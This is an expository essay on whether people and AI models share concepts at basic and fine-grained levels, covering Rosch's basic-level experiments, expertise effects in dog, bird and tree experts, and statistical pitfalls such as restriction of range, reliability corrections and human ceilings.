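# Do people and AI models agree on fine-grained concepts, and do human values depend on them?

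## What would it mean for a person and a model to share a concept?

A category is a set of things that people treat as equivalent in some way, such as trucks, weddings or trout. A concept is a person's mental representation of a category. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, distinguishes the two because a person's concept of a category can be inaccurate. Concepts let people apply what they already know to new things. For example, a student who learns that one classroom projector has a halogen bulb will expect the next projector to have one too.

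Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also sort the world into kinds. A network learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, and after training it can label a photograph of a chair that was not among the examples. Many of its groupings resemble human ones. The extent of the resemblance matters to anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values, since a rule against harming people only works if the system and the people who wrote the rule count roughly the same things as harm. Some writers on AI suspect that the resemblance holds for broad concepts but not for fine ones, and that what people value depends on the fine ones. However, "sharing a concept" and "fine" can each mean several things.

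### Levels and typical examples

A beagle is also a dog and an animal. Psychologists call the broadest category, "animal", superordinate, the narrowest, "beagle", subordinate, and the middle one, "dog", basic. People think of the basic-level name first. Someone who wants an office chair out of the way will call it "that chair", and hardly ever "that desk chair" or "that piece of furniture".

*The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on how to measure meaning with language models, gives the standard explanation of why "chair" is a basic-level category. Pieces of furniture share few concrete features, so the category is hard to sum up. Kitchen chairs share many features, but most of these are also found in other chairs. Chairs resemble one another and differ from tables, which makes "chair" easy to learn and recognise. The basic level also depends on what a person knows, so birdwatchers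 identify a sparrow where other people see a bird.

An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Familiarity explains only a little of this, since people see rugs as often as tables and still rate rugs as poor examples of furniture. According to Noba, a better explanation is that a typical member has the features common in its category and lacks those common in other categories. Penguins are less typical birds because they cannot fly and they swim like fish.

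When an item is far enough from the typical examples of a category, it becomes doubtful whether the item belongs at all. Two psychologists asked the same people twice, two weeks apart, questions such as whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil. People changed their answers about such borderline items up to 22 percent of the time.

### What a concept could be inside a network

A network turns each input, whether a picture or a word, into a long list of numbers called the input's representation, or embedding. This list is easiest to picture as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. No part of the network is labelled "dog", so researchers have looked for concepts in this space in three forms: regions, directions and single units.

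The idea of a concept as a region comes from the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that natural human concepts occupy convex regions of a mental space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) looked for this property in neural networks. In one of their two tests, they took pairs of items that a network put in the same class, picked ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two embeddings, and counted how many the network also put in that class. They found approximate convexity in models of images, audio, text, human movement and medical images. A network's region for a concept can be convex and still differ from the region a person would draw.

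A direction works more like a scale. If a researcher draws a line from "small" to "big" in a space of word embeddings, the order of animal names along it roughly matches how people judge the animals' size. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* cites such results as evidence that word embeddings contain something like mental scales. Directions also reflect taxonomies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that the main axes of variation separate the coarse branches of a taxonomy first and the finer branches after them.

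Researchers have changed their minds more than once about whether single neurons are meaningful units. The AI company Anthropic (2023) rejected the individual neuron as a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active units out of many. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as the autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are legible as they are.

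The forms overlap. Tětková and colleagues point out that a typical neuron responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it defines both a direction and a region. But a test for one form can miss a concept that is clear in another. For example, two embeddings can differ sharply in a single unit and still be so close overall that a measure of overall distance barely distinguishes them.

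### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose a person and a model look through an animal shelter's photographs and both pick out the same forty animals as dogs. They agree on the members of the category, but they may still disagree about how similar those members are. Of a chihuahua, a pug and a husky, the person thinks the husky is least like the other two because it is big, while the model chooses the pug because its face is flat. The person's typical dog is a Labrador, and the model's is a Siberian husky. They also use different default names, so the person calls a beagle in a photograph a "dog" and the model calls it a "beagle". Neither has made a mistake, and both would still get a perfect score on a test of category membership.

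The shelter example is invented, but real models do something similar. For *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to list types of everyday things across 187 categories. The dogs people named most readily were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. One model, Nemo-12B, shared three of these five but had the beagle and Siberian husky instead of the dachshund and chihuahua. Dogs were one of the categories with better agreement. Over all categories, no model matched more than a quarter of the examples people gave most readily.

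Yet when the researchers gave the models the human lists and asked them to choose the category from all 187, the models were right 84% to 98% of the time. That test was somewhat easy, because the name of a subordinate category often contains the basic name, as "Christmas tree" contains "tree". The gap is still wide enough to show that people and models can agree well on a category's members but poorly on its typical examples.

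Researchers score agreement about which items belong to a concept by clustering a model's embeddings and comparing the clusters with human categories. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well an item's cluster predicts its human category, and vice versa. The score is adjusted so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The common tool for measuring similarities is the odd-one-out test, in which a person or a model chooses which of three items belongs least with the others. Random guessing is right one time in three. The third item provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the best-known collection, with about 1.45 million human judgements on triplets drawn from 1,854 objects.

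Researchers can use Spearman's rank correlation for both similarity and typicality. It measures how closely two orderings match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to -1 for the reverse. It ignores the scale of the numbers, so human ratings from 0 to 10 can be compared with distances in an embedding space. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used it to test whether models place "robin" closer than "penguin" to "bird", as people do. Across more than 40 models, they found an adjusted mutual information (AMI) of about 0.55 for category membership, but most models had a rank correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings. Much of the doubt about whether models share people's fine-grained concepts rests on contrasts like this one, although AMI and rank correlation are on different scales and can't be compared directly.

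We can test whether a model shares people's default names for things by counting how often it uses them. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) had two small models describe 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. The basic-level name appeared in 60% of one model's answers and 52% of the other's. They treat anything above 50% as a human-like preference. That threshold is low, since people in the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's 1976 naming study gave the basic-level name 1,595 times out of 1,610. The comparison is rough because Sawyer and colleagues matched words, so a synonym would have counted as a miss.

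All these scores should be compared with a human ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another on the same task. A triplet such as knife, table and candelabra has no obvious odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets to estimate the highest accuracy anyone could reach on the large odd-one-out collection. The estimate was 67.22%, so a model that scores 60% there is doing well.

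### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

In computer vision, "fine-grained" usually means lower in the taxonomy. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) defines its subject as analysis at the subordinate level, and *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives bird species and pet breeds as examples.

Shani and colleagues use the same phrase for typicality, or how good an example of its category something is. Many of their categories are broad, such as furniture and fruit. If a model misjudges how typical a chair is as furniture, we still don't know whether it can tell a desk chair from a dining chair.

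"Fine-grained" can also refer to cases near the boundary between two categories. It has this meaning in research on word senses, where a fine-grained dictionary splits a word into senses so close that readers struggle to choose between them. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers label hard items of this kind. Their agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers merged neighbouring senses, both expert agreement and model accuracy rose. A leading model fell within the range of expert agreement on the merged senses and below it on the fine ones.

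*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes a way to test a concept's boundary. The examples in a contrast set are all close to one starting case, though their correct answers may differ. A model passes only if it gets every example in the set right.

The meanings are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same cases. *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) defines a document's typicality as its distance from the centre of its category and treats distant documents as likely to lie near a boundary. That is a fair rule of thumb, but a penguin is an atypical bird that is still clearly a bird. Narrow categories can also be easy to tell apart. Poodles and greyhounds are both subordinate kinds of dog, but few people would confuse them.

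How to interpret a model's agreement with people depends on how the test is built. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes an odd-one-out test with a "fine-grained" condition, in which all three pictures come from one category. If the category has subclasses, as dogs do, all three come from the same subclass, such as beagles. This condition therefore tests graded similarity within a category, not the ability to tell breeds apart. A separate "class-boundary" condition combines two pictures from one category with one from another, which need not be a close neighbour. People agreed with the majority of other participants 65.92% of the time in the fine-grained condition and 89.21% in the class-boundary condition, so a raw score that would be excellent in the fine-grained condition could be poor in the class-boundary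 one.

### The argument under test

With these terms in place, the suspicion about AI and values becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agreement between people and models is good at the basic level.
2. It fails at finer levels.
3. Value-bearing distinctions, meaning differences between cases that change what people judge good, permissible or harmful, lie at those finer levels.
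4. So broad agreement is poor evidence of agreement about values.

Premise 1 would be false if models fell well short of the human ceiling on everyday categories such as dog and chair. It would be weaker than it sounds if models scored well only on category membership.

Premise 2 would be false if models stayed as close to the human ceiling on fine distinctions as on basic ones. A drop in raw scores is not enough to establish the premise, because people may also agree less with one another on the same items. The premise also suggests that agreement falls steadily as concepts get narrower, and there is already some evidence against that. Pedrotti and colleagues found that models chose the right superordinate category from 12 options only 38% to 64% of the time, but did far better with 187 basic categories.

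Premise 3 would be false if most of the distinctions people care about were broad, like the one between a person and an object, or if they cut across the taxonomy. Poison and gift are categories that cut across it, because their members come from many different branches. Similarly, whether taking a neighbour's bicycle is theft depends on whether the neighbour gave permission, which no finer classification of bicycles would reveal. Some distinctions that human values depend on may be fine only in the boundary sense.

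The conclusion could fail even if every premise were true on some reading. If premise 2 holds for typicality and premise 3 holds for boundary cases, the two don't combine to support the conclusion. Whether broad agreement is "poor evidence" also depends on how the two sorts of agreement vary across models. If the models that match people better on broad categories also match them better on value-bearing distinctions, then broad agreement is useful evidence, even though every model does worse on those distinctions.

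## At which level do people agree with one another, and what does expertise change?

People give very nearly the same answer as one another for everyday objects such as chairs. For finer categories, especially those of plants and animals, the answer depends on who is asked and what they use the category for. This complicates the first two premises, which compare models with people as if people gave a single answer.

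### The experiments behind the basic level

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) reports twelve experiments on whether one level of a taxonomy stands out from the rest. In the first, 200 students had 90 seconds per category name to list every attribute they could think of. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it, so the count measures agreement. The count was three for "furniture", averaged nine for "table", "lamp" and "chair", and averaged 10.3 for narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs and floor lamps. Most of the increase therefore came between "furniture" and names like "chair".

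Other tasks pointed to the same level. When students described the muscle movements they make while using objects, their descriptions had no movements in common for musical instruments in general. They had an average of 16.7 in common for guitars, pianos and drums, and 16.2 for narrower kinds such as grand pianos.

The researchers also blended the outlines of two objects into one average shape. When both outlines came from the same basic category, such as two chairs, students named the category correctly for 25 of 32 blends. When the outlines came from different categories, such as a chair and a bed, and students recognised neither, they did no better than chance at choosing "furniture". Recognition was also fastest at the basic level. Students who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm that the picture matched a basic name such as "chair", 591 for a broader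 name such as "furniture" and 659 for a narrower one such as "living-room chair".

Students strongly preferred basic-level names, and not because they didn't know the narrower ones. In one version of the naming task, the pictures included two kinds of each object, so only the narrower name would tell them apart. Students still gave the basic name 530 times out of 540. Outside the plant and animal categories, a separate group of students had little trouble matching the narrower names to pictures.

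Even small children share these categories. When three-year-olds saw sets such as two cats and a car, they picked the two that were "the same kind of thing" 99% of the time. When the matching pair was two different kinds of animal or vehicle, they were right only 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Students agreed on slightly more attributes for kitchen chairs than for chairs, so the attribute counts don't show that people agree at the basic level and disagree below it. The basic level stood out because moving down to it from the more general level added many agreed attributes. People can agree on what beagles have in common and still disagree about which of three beagles is the odd one out, as they did with such triplets in Muttenthaler and colleagues' test.

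These findings all concern concrete objects. In a footnote, Rosch and colleagues point out that for abstract categories such as causality and democracy, shapes and movements don't coincide with the other attributes. Many categories that matter to human values, such as harm and consent, are also abstract, so we can't assume that they have a basic level of this kind.

### Why the middle level wins

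Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level with cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some feature. Feathers have high cue validity for "bird" because nearly everything with feathers is a bird. The researchers added up the cue validities of a category's attributes and proposed that the total is highest at the basic level.

But every dog is also an animal, so any feature that indicates a dog indicates an animal at least as strongly. If we add up the same features for both, "animal" always scores at least as high as "dog". Rosch and colleagues acknowledge that the widest category would always score highest if their total were a true probability. They reply that it isn't one, and that it covers only the attributes a category's members share, which are few for a superordinate category. But then someone has to decide which attributes belong to each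 category before calculating the total, and much of the result depends on that decision.

The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed a better measure in 1985, called category utility:

category utility = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the share of all things that belong to category c, P(f|c) is the share of the category's members that have feature f, and P(f) is the share of all things that have f. The sum runs over all features.

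The squares come from a simple model of guessing. If 80% of birds fly, and someone guesses "it flies" for 80% of birds at random, then they correctly guess "it flies" for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of birds. The bracket therefore measures how much knowing the category improves guessing. Multiplying by P(c) lowers the score of categories that rarely come up.

Suppose a room contains four pieces of furniture, two parrots, a poodle and a beagle, and we track five features. All four animals breathe. Only the two dogs bark, have fur and have paws, and only the beagle has a three-coloured coat.

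For "dog", P(c) is 2/8, or 0.25. A dog in this room certainly has the first four features and has an even chance of the fifth, so the squares add up to 4.25. For a random thing in the room, the probabilities are 0.5 for breathing, 0.25 for each of the three dog features and 0.125 for the coat, and their squares add up to about 0.45. The difference is 3.80, and a quarter of that is 0.95. The same steps give the other scores:

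| Category | Share of things in the room | Total cue validity over all five features | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4/8 | 5.00 | 0.68 |
| Dog | 2/8 | 4.50 | 0.95 |
| Beagle | 1/8 | 2.75 | 0.57 |

Cue validity is highest for "animal", the widest category, while category utility is highest for "dog". "Animal" has lower category utility because it leaves most of the features uncertain, and "beagle" does because it covers one thing and adds only one feature to what "dog" already implies.

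The highest-scoring level depends on which features a person knows. If a beagle breeder knows six more features that only the beagle has, "beagle" scores 1.31 and "dog" 1.30. So the same formula that gives most people one privileged level can give an expert two that are almost equally useful.

### The puzzle of living things

Rosch and colleagues had expected robin, trout and maple to be basic-level categories. The anthropologist Brent Berlin had evidence that names for plants at roughly this level, the biologist's genus, are the first to develop in a language. But the students treated "bird", "fish" and "tree" as basic-level categories, like "chair". They agreed on 11 attributes for "bird" and an average of only 14.7 for cardinals, eagles and sparrows. The researchers suspected that their city-dwelling students didn't know enough about nature to use the finer level.

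The answers of one participant, a former airplane mechanic, suggested that knowledge could matter a lot. He listed far more attributes of airplanes than anyone else did. Most people picture an airplane from the top or side, but he pictured the underside and the engines.

*Conceptual organization*, Medin and Waxman's review of research across cultures, gives two other possible explanations. People in industrial societies may have fewer species around them, so coarser categories are good enough. Or the two fields may have disagreed because anthropologists relied on naming and psychologists on perceptual tasks.

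To compare populations on the same measure, Medin and others used a reasoning task. They told people, for example, that downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme, and asked how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it. The students' confidence fell most sharply between woodpeckers and birds, as Berlin's work would predict, rather than above "bird", as Rosch's results suggest. The Itzaj Maya, who live in the Guatemalan rainforest and know its species well, gave virtually the same results. *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) reports the same privileged level for the Itzaj and for people raised in Michigan.

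So the students' lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. People who call a woodpecker "a bird" still treat woodpeckers as the important category when they reason. This complicates premise 1, because the same people may privilege one level for naming and another for inference. Proffitt (1997) also reports in *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level* that no level of biological categories met the criteria for a basic level, so there may be no single level to find.

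People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Medin and Waxman report that students relied on how similar two animals are, so they expected a disease of sparrows to spread to robins more readily than to pheasants. The Itzaj sometimes gave the same answer but justified it by ecology. They might say that both birds eat an insect that carries the disease. Comparing only the answers would count this as agreement, even though the two groups could disagree about another pair of animals.

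### What dog and bird experts do differently

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the effect of knowledge directly. They recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, for each of three tasks. Everyone answered questions about both dogs and birds, so each group served as novices in the other's field.

In the first task, people had two minutes to list the features of each category. The researchers counted a feature as new only if the person hadn't already listed it for a broader category. In the third task, people saw a category name and then a picture, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. The table gives the average number of new features (behaviours, body parts, and size or colour) and the average time people took to confirm a correct name.

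| | New features for "dog" or "bird" | New features for a breed or species | Time to confirm "dog" or "bird" | Time to confirm a breed or species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts on dogs | 7.7 | 7.8 | 630 ms | 608 ms |
| Dog experts on birds | 8.2 | 5.9 | 737 ms | 824 ms |
| Bird experts on birds | 8.0 | 8.0 | 616 ms | 635 ms |
| Bird experts on dogs | 8.8 | 5.6 | 638 ms | 731 ms |

Outside their field, the experts, like Rosch's students, listed fewer new features and responded more slowly at the narrower level. Inside it, the two levels were about equal, much as in the beagle breeder's case. The experts' extra knowledge was almost all about breeds and species, and they listed no more features for "bird" or "dog" than novices did.

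At the basic level, people described only 14% of the parts they listed and left the rest plain, as in "beak". At the narrower level they described 78%, as in "elongated beak". This fits the claim in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) that the basic level differs in kind from the others. All birds have beaks, so to tell one species from another a person has to know how their beaks differ.

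In the naming task, which asked people to name pictures as quickly as possible, bird experts used the species name 74% of the time, while dog experts named the breed only 40% of the time. Outside their own fields, people used the narrower name 21% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor attribute the gap between the two groups of experts to how they spend their time. Birdwatchers identify species at a glance, whereas dog experts handle, train, groom and breed dogs, usually of one or two breeds.

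Tanaka and Taylor conclude that the experts had gained easier access to the narrower level, but that their basic level had not moved down. "Bird" is still the widest category whose members look alike, whatever a person knows about them, and the experts were no faster at confirming species than at confirming "bird".

In a 1997 study of songbird experts, Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis also found that the original basic level kept its privileged status. Tanaka (2005) cites their study as evidence that experts prefer to identify things at a more specific level. The two readings are compatible, because an expert can gain quick access to "warbler" without losing quick access to "bird". But in *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) call the change a "downward shift", which readers could easily take to mean that the old level lost its importance.

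Because expertise mostly adds to the levels below the basic level rather than replacing it, experts and novices can still share broad categories such as "bird" and differ mainly on finer ones. Premise 2 predicts the same pattern between models and people, but here it appears between two groups of people.

Expertise doesn't always sharpen fine distinctions. Tanaka and Taylor mention a 1984 study in which experienced clinical psychologists had less distinct categories than students did. They suggest that abstract categories, such as those used in psychological assessment, may differ in structure from categories of objects. The findings on birds may therefore not apply to moral concepts.

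### Tree experts and their jobs

Dog and bird experts differed both in what they knew and in what they did with it. A 1997 study of tree experts by Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch and colleagues separates the two better, because its participants all knew trees well but worked with them for different purposes. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes the method. The experts were Chicago-area taxonomists in research and education, landscapers, and maintenance workers who plant, prune and remove trees in parks. Each sorted cards naming 48 kinds of tree into groups that "go together by nature". They then combined their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones, and explained their choices.

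Across the whole sample, most of the groups people sorted trees into followed botanical lines. But the landscapers also made groups such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers made a group of weed trees, which tend to grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. The taxonomists made no groups based on use.

Experts' fine categories depend on their goals as well as their knowledge. A landscaper presumably knows that silver maples and sugar maples are both maples, but separating them is sensible for someone who has to plant trees along a street. Some of these categories also cut across the botanical taxonomy. Weed trees, for example, come from several unrelated branches, much as the categories of poisons and gifts each include unrelated kinds of things.

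Goals also affect typicality. Lynch and colleagues asked 24 of these experts and 20 students to rate how good an example of a tree each of the 48 kinds was. Average similarity to other trees, the usual explanation of typicality, didn't account for either group's ratings. Students gave high ratings to trees whose names they knew, while experts favored tall trees and gave weedy ones low ratings. The eastern cottonwood is the tallest tree on the list but also one of the weediest, and the experts ranked it only 29th.

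Students and experts disagreed sharply about some trees. Students ranked the Amur maple first of 48, perhaps because "maple" was familiar, but experts ranked this small tree 46th. Students ranked the tulip tree last, while experts ranked it 18th. The rank correlation between the two full rankings is only about 0.38.

A whole culture can share the goals that matter. Lynch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which the anthropologist Scott Atran asked Michigan students and Itzaj Maya which birds were the "true" birds. For both groups, small perching birds such as sparrows were the most similar to other birds. The students chose these as the true birds, but the Itzaj chose turkeys, explaining that the wild turkey is beautiful and has tasty meat.

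### Whose judgement should a model match?

Shani and colleagues found low typicality scores for models, mostly below 0.2. By the same measure, Chicago's tree experts would score only 0.38 against students, even though they understand trees. A low score against lay ratings therefore can't, by itself, show that a model lacks the concept. The 0.38 comes from one category and two small groups, so it isn't a general standard for models.

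A model trained on a lot of specialist text may differ from lay raters in the way an expert does. For instance, a language model that lists more kinds of orchid than most people do may be accurate about orchids but predict poorly what most people would say. A test against lay raters alone can't distinguish expertise from ignorance, since both lower the score. Testing the model against experts as well can separate the two, because a model that has an expert's concept should agree with experts more than with lay people. If it agrees with neither group, its extra vocabulary isn't evidence of expertise.

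The choice of experts also matters, because a model could match taxonomists closely and still miss the groups that landscapers use. Comparing the model only with taxonomists would not reveal this mismatch. Studies that take their correct answers from a scientific taxonomy are particularly at risk, because they in effect use taxonomists as their standard.

The human ceiling has to be calculated from the same people whose judgments set the standard. If a researcher pools ratings from students and tree experts, the raters will disagree more, the ceiling will fall, and an unchanged model will seem closer to human performance. Calculating a separate ceiling for each group avoids this and shows whether a fine distinction is hard for everyone or only for people who have never needed it.

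The right group to use as a standard depends on what the model is for. An app that names trees for walkers should know what walkers call them, while a botanical archive needs the taxonomists' categories. A city that wants a model to identify weed trees for removal needs the category its maintenance workers use, and a model could learn the whole botanical taxonomy without learning that category.

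## Can the way agreement is measured create a drop at fine levels?

A correlation or accuracy score can fall as categories get narrower even when the model matches people just as well as it did on broader ones. Such a fall is the usual evidence for Premise 2, that agreement between people and models fails at finer levels.

### A drop with no loss of fidelity

Suppose a person and a model each rate many things, including dogs, cats, chairs and trucks, on how similar they are to one particular beagle. Each rating is the thing's true similarity plus random noise.

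Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Dogs are much more like a beagle than trucks are, so differences between categories add more variance to the true similarities (9) than differences within a category do (1). The noise in each set of ratings also has a variance of 1.

When two sets of ratings are equally spread out, their correlation is the variance they share divided by the total variance of either set. Over all the items, the person and the model share 9 + 1 = 10 of 11 units of variance, so the correlation is 10/11, or 0.91. Among the dogs alone, they share 1 of 2 units, so it is 0.5. The correlation is lower among the dogs because the true differences are smaller, while the noise is the same size. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

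A second person with the same amount of noise would also score 0.91 and 0.5 against the first, so these are the human ceilings. If we divide each of the model's scores by the matching human ceiling, we get 1 both times, and the drop disappears.

The same arithmetic can hide a real failure. Imagine another model whose ratings reflect the category averages plus noise, with no information about differences within a category:

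| Compared with the first person | All items | Dogs only |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| The first model | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| A model with category averages only | 0.86 | 0 |

This model gets a high score of 0.86 even though it can't identify which dogs are most like a beagle. Something similar happened in a real dataset. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) compared image models with brain recordings from people looking at photographs of Berlin streets. Everyone saw the photographs in the same two batches. Similarities based only on which batch a photograph was in reached 78% of the human ceiling until the researchers removed the differences between batches.

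Restriction of range is also easy to find in practice. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) reports that correlations between automatic speech-quality scores and listeners' ratings changed markedly when the researchers split the recordings into narrower quality bands. Rank correlation was affected too. We should expect the same in studies such as *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), which compares networks with people on sets containing only animals or only furniture, and on one mixed set.

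### Correcting for a narrow range

Psychologists know this problem from admissions tests. A university sees later grades only for the students it admitted, and since most of them did well on the test, the test looks like a poor predictor. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the two standard formulas. The first is for direct restriction, where the selection uses one of the two correlated variables itself:

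corrected r = r(S/s) / √[1 + r²(S²/s² − 1)]

Here r is the correlation in the narrow set, and S and s are that variable's standard deviations (the square roots of its variance) in the full and narrow sets.

The second is for indirect restriction, where the selection uses some third variable z. If k is S²/s² − 1 for z, then:

corrected r = (r_xy + r_zx r_zy k) / √[(1 + r_zx² k)(1 + r_zy² k)]

Choosing only dogs is indirect restriction, because it narrows the true similarities but leaves the noise alone. With true similarity as z, k is 10/1 − 1 = 9, and r_zx and r_zy are both √0.5. The indirect formula gives (0.5 + 4.5)/(1 + 4.5), or 0.91, which matches the correlation over all items. The direct formula gives 0.80, so a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that some of the drop was real. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017)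 found the same bias in simulated admissions. When 20% of applicants got in, the direct formula was 0.10 too low on average, and the indirect formula was 0.01 too low.

The indirect formula requires the correlation within each category, the standard deviations of z in the full and narrow sets, and z's correlations with both sets of ratings. Nobody can observe true similarity, so researchers need a substitute, such as average ratings from a separate group of people.

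Both formulas assume a straight-line relationship and errors of equal size across the whole range. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of admissions testing, argues that researchers rarely test such assumptions. The equal-error assumption could easily be false here, since people may be less consistent when comparing two dogs than when comparing a dog with a truck.

### Correcting for noisy ratings

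The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of its variance that isn't noise. Unreliable ratings pull a correlation towards zero, which psychologists call attenuation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the standard correction:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the data in half, correlating the halves, and adjusting the result upwards because half the data is noisier than all of it. In the beagle example, both sets of ratings have a reliability of 10/11 over all items and 1/2 among dogs, so the corrected correlation is 1 at both levels.

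Reliability also depends on how many people rate each item. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives the reliability of an average over k raters as the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and 1/k of the noise variance. Averaging ten people's ratings would raise the reliability among dogs from 0.5 to 0.91, but over all items only from 0.91 to 0.99. A study with few raters per item will therefore tend to show a larger drop than one with many.

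Even averages can be very unreliable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared language models with workers who rated AI answers to workplace tasks. The workers' average ratings for each occupation had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. Even a perfect model's expected correlation with an average can't exceed the square root of that average's reliability, which is about 0.30 here.

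How to correct for noise in the model is less clear. Tan and Deng point out that a model that always gives the same output for the same image has no measurement noise, so they divide only by the square root of the human reliability. If what we called the model's noise is really a fixed set of errors, this correction gives an agreement of 0.95 over all items and 0.71 among dogs. The drop at the fine level then returns, although the model still does as well as a second person at both levels.

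Both results are correct, because they measure different things. Fixed errors in similarity matter more when the differences are small, just as a kitchen scale that is off by a gram is still fine for flour but useless for saffron. This would be a good reason to be careful with the model's fine distinctions, but it doesn't support premise 2, which requires models to fall further below the human ceiling at finer levels.

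Correcting for unreliability can also overstate agreement. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that underestimated reliabilities for short questionnaires inflated the corrected human correlations. If a study underestimated human reliability only at the fine level, the correction would inflate the model's agreement with people there and could hide a real drop.

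### Choosing a human ceiling

Researchers usually calculate an upper and a lower bound for the ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares each person with the average of everyone, including that person, for the upper bound, and with the average of everyone else for the lower bound.

The upper bound is too high when the data are noisy, because each person's own noise is part of the average they are compared with. Tan and Deng measured this before a photograph appeared, when the brain recordings could not contain information about it. With 61 people, the upper bound was still 0.128, while the lower bound was 0. Since ratings of fine distinctions are often noisier, dividing by the upper bound can create a drop in measured agreement at fine levels.

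Models can beat the lower bound because they may capture what most people have in common, while each person's quirks lower that person's score. The ceiling also has to use the same kind of comparison as the model's score. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, notes that it calculates its ceiling by comparing pairs of people but scores each model against the average of ten people, which could be easier to match.

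In the beagle example, such a mismatch would reverse the result. Against the average of a very large group, the first model would score 0.95 over all items and 0.71 among dogs. Dividing these scores by the ceilings for pairs of people (0.91 and 0.5) gives 1.05 and 1.41, so the model would seem better than human, especially at the fine level.

### Guessing and the number of options

A model that can answer half the questions on a test and picks at random on the rest will score, on average, 75% with two options per question, 55% with ten, and 50.5% with a hundred. Fine-grained tests often have more options (there are more breeds of dog than kinds of pet), so raw accuracy can fall even if the model can answer the same share of questions without guessing.

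The usual correction for guessing is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) applies it to a test with four options, where chance is 25%. In the example above, the correction gives 0.5 for all three tests. But it can't correct for difficulty, and a longer list usually includes more wrong options that are close to the right answer. Guessing also doesn't explain every difference between levels, since the models that Pedrotti and colleagues tested did better at the level with more options.

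Odd-one-out tests have the same guessing rate, one in three, at every level, but their ceilings differ. We can allow for both by measuring where a model's score falls between the guessing rate and the ceiling. Using the ceilings that Muttenthaler and colleagues report, a model that scored 60% in both conditions would be 82% of the way from guessing to the ceiling in the fine-grained condition, but only 48% of the way in the class-boundary condition.

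Chance also affects how often a person and a model are right or wrong on the same items. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If each is right 60% of the time, they will agree on 52%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this expected agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the guessing correction and would be 0 in both cases. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa still depends partly on accuracy, and that it is undefined when neither makes any errors. On an easy test of basic categories, kappa may depend on only a few mistakes.

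### One model, several scores

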